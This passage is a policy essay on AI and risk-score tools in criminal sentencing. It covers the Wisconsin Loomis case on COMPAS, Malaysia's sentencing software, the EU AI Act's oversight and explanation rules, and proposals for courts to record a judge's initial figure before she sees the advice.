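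The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, and no justice dissented. On secrecy, Bradley contrasted the case with *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions with answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could correct any errors. On the second argument, the court accepted that the score describes groups and said that letting it determine the sentence would raise due process problems. On the third, it reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis didn't bring a separate equal protection claim, so the court didn't decide one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

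Under the ruling, a judge may use a risk score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision and set the conditions of that supervision. The judge may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to reconcile. If a judge diverts one man from prison because of his low score, the score has helped determine whether he is imprisoned, and a man with a high score misses the same chance because of his. Virginia's judges, as described earlier, seem to have read the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a warning.

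The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five cautions:

- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the scores overstate the risk of minority offenders.
- No one has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
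- Northpointe built the tool for the corrections department to use, not for sentencing.

None of these cautions lets anyone test the formula. Suppose it adds three points for each arrest, and a defendant has 12 arrests, four of which the police dropped without charge. If he knew the weights, he could argue that 12 of his 36 points came from the dropped arrests. If he doesn't know them, he can only confirm that the number of arrests is right and complain in general terms that arrests are a poor guide. The cautions are also the same in every case. A judge can learn from them that some scores may be too high, but not whether this one is, or by how much, so even a conscientious judge has no way to correct for the problem.

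Outsiders can still test a secret formula by comparing its scores with later arrests. ProPublica did this in Florida, and several states had done it earlier, with varied results. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study found that the COMPAS general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. Such studies measure the tool's performance across thousands of people, so Loomis can't learn from them why he got a high score.

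COMPAS's secret formula also may not be much more accurate than a simple public one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. A court could print a formula like that on the form. Abrahamson also wanted trial judges to evaluate a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her own court had found this difficult. It repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

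### The sentencing tool in Malaysia

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, gave their magistrates software that recommended sentences. Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, developed it, according to SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022). The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the software initially covered only drug possession and rape. It based its recommendations on court records from 2014 to 2019, according to Chee's *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (2020). In February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu consulted it before sentencing two defendants who had pleaded guilty, which SoyaCincau (2020) described as a first for Malaysia.

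The judiciary began to extend the system to the Malay peninsula in 2021. The University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) describes how that version works. The judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity. The software returns a recommended range based on comparable cases from Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, so a court in Kuala Lumpur gets a range that may not match the practice of its own region. Virginia later removed two of these inputs, employment and marriage, from its risk forms.

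Malaysia has told the United Nations that the system is a "non-binding guideline for judges", and the reported cases support this. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), a case about 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, the system suggested a 10-month sentence. The magistrate imposed 12 months to deter other offenders, and the High Court then reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800.

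In a 2025 appeal, a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine argued that his 10-month sentence, the term the system had recommended, was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. The court was deciding whether the magistrate had made a legal error, not whether the recommendation was sound. The system had suggested the same term for Denis, who had a seventh of the quantity. Other facts, such as earlier convictions, may explain this, but the defence would need to see the comparable cases to find out.

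Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, was taken aback when a court in Sabah used an AI system to help sentence his client. According to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022), he was uneasy that courts were using it before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it. He also objected that there had been no proper consultation, and he called the system unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code doesn't provide for AI in court. His complaint differs from Loomis's because, even with the full formula, he could still have asked who had authorised the court to use it.

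The Sarawak Tribune had quoted an assurance that lawyers and defendants would learn how the system worked and what outcome to expect before they decided how to plead. That would give the defence time to look for mistakes. But a defendant who hears "10 months" before he pleads may take it as an offer, although the magistrate can impose 12.

Malaysia's federal authorities aimed to finish a nationwide trial of the AI sentencing tools in April 2022, according to The Star. In July 2026, the University of Oxford still listed the tools as in use in several states. Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings and no compulsory AI training for judges. The government expected to introduce an AI governance bill in the second half of 2026, but nothing it had published about the bill dealt with criminal procedure. The Malaysian Bar told its members in 2025 not to use generative AI to predict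 the outcome of cases, and Oxford found no reports of defence lawyers using AI, so the magistrate may have a forecast when the defence has none of its own.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written more of these protections into legislation. Annex III of its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A system would normally qualify if it recommends a sentence, estimates jail time for a judge to consult before sentencing, or uses a language model to analyze a criminal file. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, don't qualify. Article 5 bans software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human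 assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. One exemption covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The alert for unusual sentences described earlier might qualify, because the judge enters her own figure first. But the exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, and an estimate based on a defendant's age, job and record could count as profiling. A court would be safer assuming the high-risk rules apply.

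Under Article 14 of those rules, the developer must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. That person must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The court must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

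The Act's duty on automation bias requires only awareness. Awareness didn't protect the legal professionals in the dice experiments from anchoring, so a training session on automation bias may satisfy the Act without changing many sentences. Hiding the advice until the judge enters her own figure would at least create a record of how far she moved after seeing it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A prison sentence has legal effects, and most defendants would say that it harms them in one of these ways. But the right covers only decisions taken on the basis of the system's output. A judge who looked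 at the estimate could say that she reached her own view and deny that her decision was based on it. Without a record of her judgement before she saw the estimate, the defendant can't show otherwise. Even when the right applies, an explanation of the system's role doesn't necessarily include the weights in its formula.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is doubtful whether a defendant could use it before then.

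### England warns against prediction while Korea plans for it

The most recent official advice in England and Wales is Sir Brian Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). The government asked Leveson, a retired senior judge, how to deal with a backlog of nearly 80,000 Crown Court cases. According to the news site Legal Cheek, he warns against "predictive" tools that use data to forecast outcomes, because they could be biased. He wants AI used "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making".

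Leveson is enthusiastic about most other uses of AI. In his overview, he recommends using AI to summarise evidence schedules and help schedule cases, and using technology to prepare pre-sentence reports. He would also allow AI interpreting at preliminary hearings, but not at trial or sentencing. *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II* calls his vision of AI "borderline utopian".

South Korea's judiciary has treated sentencing as a suitable use of AI. Its Supreme Court set up an advisory committee in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court announced establishment of Judicial Artificial Intelligence Committee*. In August, the committee backed gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing. MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reports that the committee required someone to verify that the technology is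 fair and reliable, and judges to keep the final review. The Judicial AI Roadmap followed in December and lists improving sentencing among its tasks.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Leveson distinguishes between types of tool, rejecting forecasts of reoffending but accepting software that helps prepare the report a judge reads before sentencing. But that report, like the burglary memos, can change a sentence by what it emphasises. English police forces also already use AI to predict who will reoffend, at an earlier stage of the criminal justice process, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*.

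The Korean committee's limit concerns who makes the decision, so it can accept a forecast if a judge reviews it. Korea's practical guidance covers more modest uses of AI than its roadmap does. The criminal law examples in a new guidebook for judges include calculating how long a defendant has been in detention, Asia Business Daily reports, and a clerk can check the result against a calendar.

No one yet knows how AI advice affects defendants' sentences in the UK or Korea. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) found no UK study of how AI assistance had affected the people in whose cases it was used. Korea's condition that the technology be reliable does not specify what a sentencing tool should do reliably.

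### Should punishment rest on one person's judgement?

These policies avoid a disagreement of principle about whether a prediction should have any influence on punishment.

One side holds that punishment is more than a number of months. A court also condemns a particular man for what he did, through a judge with the authority to speak for the community. He may address her before she decides, but that right matters only if his words could change her mind. If he asks why he got 30 months and not 24, she has to give a reason that concerns him or his crime. The fact that courts usually give 36 doesn't explain why other people deserved that sentence, let alone why he does, and a prediction based on past sentences would be just as accurate if the earlier judges had been vindictive. Advice can also leave no one responsible for the extra months, because the developer only predicted them, the judge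 only consulted the prediction, and the judges behind the data never saw this man. Wisconsin law reflects part of this view, because an appeal court there can overturn a sentence that lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process".

The other side points to a man whose judge gives him 40 months when a colleague in the next courtroom would have given him 20. Nothing about him or his crime explains the difference. Both judges could write good reasons for their figures, so the reasons evidently don't determine the number. Each judge's mental formula is also more secret than Northpointe's. No one can list its inputs, run it again with one fact changed or check its errors across 10,000 cases, and the court doesn't attach a caution that it hasn't been validated. A defendant with an experienced lawyer may learn which judges are harsh and negotiate accordingly, but other defendants lack that advantage.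 On this view, a court that refuses consistent advice lets sentences depend on which judge a defendant happens to get, and wrongly treats the result as individual justice. Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) reports that Malaysia's courts adopted their system largely to help judges analyse past sentences and sentence consistently.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that guidelines and appeals also make sentences more consistent, through published rules and reasons that a defendant can argue against. This argument is weaker against an open tool than against a secret one. Guidelines can also leave a wide range of sentences, and they may rest on past practice, as Virginia's do for most nonviolent offenders. But a public body adopted the guidelines and has to defend them, and they don't change with a software update. A legislature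 could require the same of a jail-time estimate.

The case for consistency also has a weakness, because advice that pulls judges towards the average shrinks justified differences between sentences as well as arbitrary ones. The man who returned the jewellery would get less credit for doing so.

The two sides could agree on a limited use of jail-time estimates. Equal treatment is a proper concern at sentencing, and an estimate is evidence of what similar offenders receive. A judge could therefore cite it to avoid an unjustified disparity, provided that the tool's comparable cases really are comparable. But the estimate is not evidence of what the defendant deserves, so she would need other reasons for everything else in the sentence. A strict opponent would still object that an average of past sentences deserves no moral weight, and showing that the tool is accurate would not answer that objection.

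### Is it enough that the judge decides?

Governments and courts usually answer the first side by pointing out that a human makes the decision. Malaysia calls its recommendations non-binding, and Korea's committee insists on a judge's final review. In Wisconsin, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately in *Loomis* that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. The state made the same argument at the US Supreme Court, where its *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) described a judge who considers a risk assessment but does not base the sentence on it.

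Roggensack defines relying on something as depending on it or placing full confidence in it, and considering something as observing or weighing it. Weighing a factor is pointless if it can never change the result, so "considering" must allow a weight of advice above 0. The ruling sets no upper limit on that weight and gives an appeal court no way to measure it.

If the burglary judge moves from 24 months to 30 after seeing the estimate of 36, she may have learned something about the going rate, or the number may simply have pulled her upwards. She made the decision herself in both cases, but the sentence rests on her own judgement and reasons only if she learned something.

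In *Loomis*, the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and that it only reinforced his view of the other factors. The Supreme Court accepted this. But he was defending a sentence he had already passed, and he had no earlier figure on record to compare it with. He may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Still, an appeal court can't tell from the judge's statement whether the score contributed nothing, and so could have been left out, or affected the sentence in a way the ruling forbids.

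Small changes to individual sentences also add up. Suppose a court sentences 500 burglars a year, the estimates average six months above the judges' initial judgements, and the judges give the estimates a weight of 0.3. Sentences then rise by 1.8 months on average, and the court imposes 75 extra years of custody. A judge decided every case, and probably none of the defendants could prove that the software had affected his sentence.

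Saying that "the judge decides" therefore identifies who is accountable for a sentence, but doesn't explain how she reached it. To meet the first side's objection, the judge would have to record her own figure before seeing the advice, then justify any change with a fact about the case or a specific concern about equal treatment. If she couldn't, she would have to return to her initial figure. A judge could still invent a reason for a number that had already influenced her, so the court would also have to look for patterns across many cases, such as judges who often find reasons to follow harsh advice but rarely lenient advice.

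### The record a court should keep

A defendant can challenge the advice only if the court has kept the evidence. The table shows a record for the burglary case.

| Entry | Burglary case | What the defence can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Version 4.2, trained on sentences up to the end of 2025 | Whether the law has changed since then |
| Inputs and their sources | Age 22, one earlier theft, guilty plea; no field for returned goods | Wrong or missing facts |
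| Estimate and error range | 36 months; 22 to 50, with 90 percent coverage for burglaries | Whether the tool is accurate for this offence |
| Initial judgement | 24 months, entered before the estimate appeared | Whether the sentence moved towards the advice |
| Final sentence | 24 months | Whether it is lawful and matches the reasons |
| Reasons for following or departing | Below the estimate because he returned the jewellery and apologised before the police identified him | Whether the reasons are true and relevant |

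The judge should fill in the last entry in every case. "Within the range" is not a reason for the sentence, because the range for this burglary includes both 24 and 48 months.

The defence needs notice of the advice before sentencing, but early notice can influence the judge's initial judgement. If the prosecutor opens by saying that the software estimates 36 months, the judge hears the advice before entering her own figure. The court can avoid this by withholding the estimate at first and disclosing only the tool's version and inputs to both sides before the hearing, so that they can correct mistakes. The judge then hears their arguments and enters her initial judgement. The court next shows the estimate to everyone at once, and both sides get a few minutes to respond before she passes sentence. This adds a step to every hearing, and the lawyers would have to agree not to quote estimates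 from their own software.

The court should also keep each version of the tool in working order, so that the defence can run it again with one input changed. Loomis could then have found out what his score would have been with eight arrests instead of 12, even if Northpointe had kept its formula secret. A rerun shows how much a fact changes the score, but someone independent still has to examine the formula and the data to judge whether it should change the score that much. The EU Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal or a later motion can come long after that, so a court should keep the record for at least as long as the defendant can challenge the sentence.

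Judges may resist disclosing their initial judgements. A defence lawyer would use any increase after the advice as a ground for appeal, and a judge who expects this might enter a high initial figure to avoid having to increase it later. The court could seal the figure and release it only to an appeal court and auditors. This would protect the judge's deliberations, but the defendant would have to appeal without knowing whether his sentence changed after the advice. Full disclosure is fairer to him, if the law makes clear that a change with a sound reason is not an error.

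The appeal court should add its own reasons to the same record. In *Denis*, the published reasons explain why the magistrate imposed 12 months instead of the suggested 10, but not why the High Court then reduced the sentence. Later defendants therefore can't tell whether the appeal judge was correcting the magistrate or agreeing with the software's suggestion.
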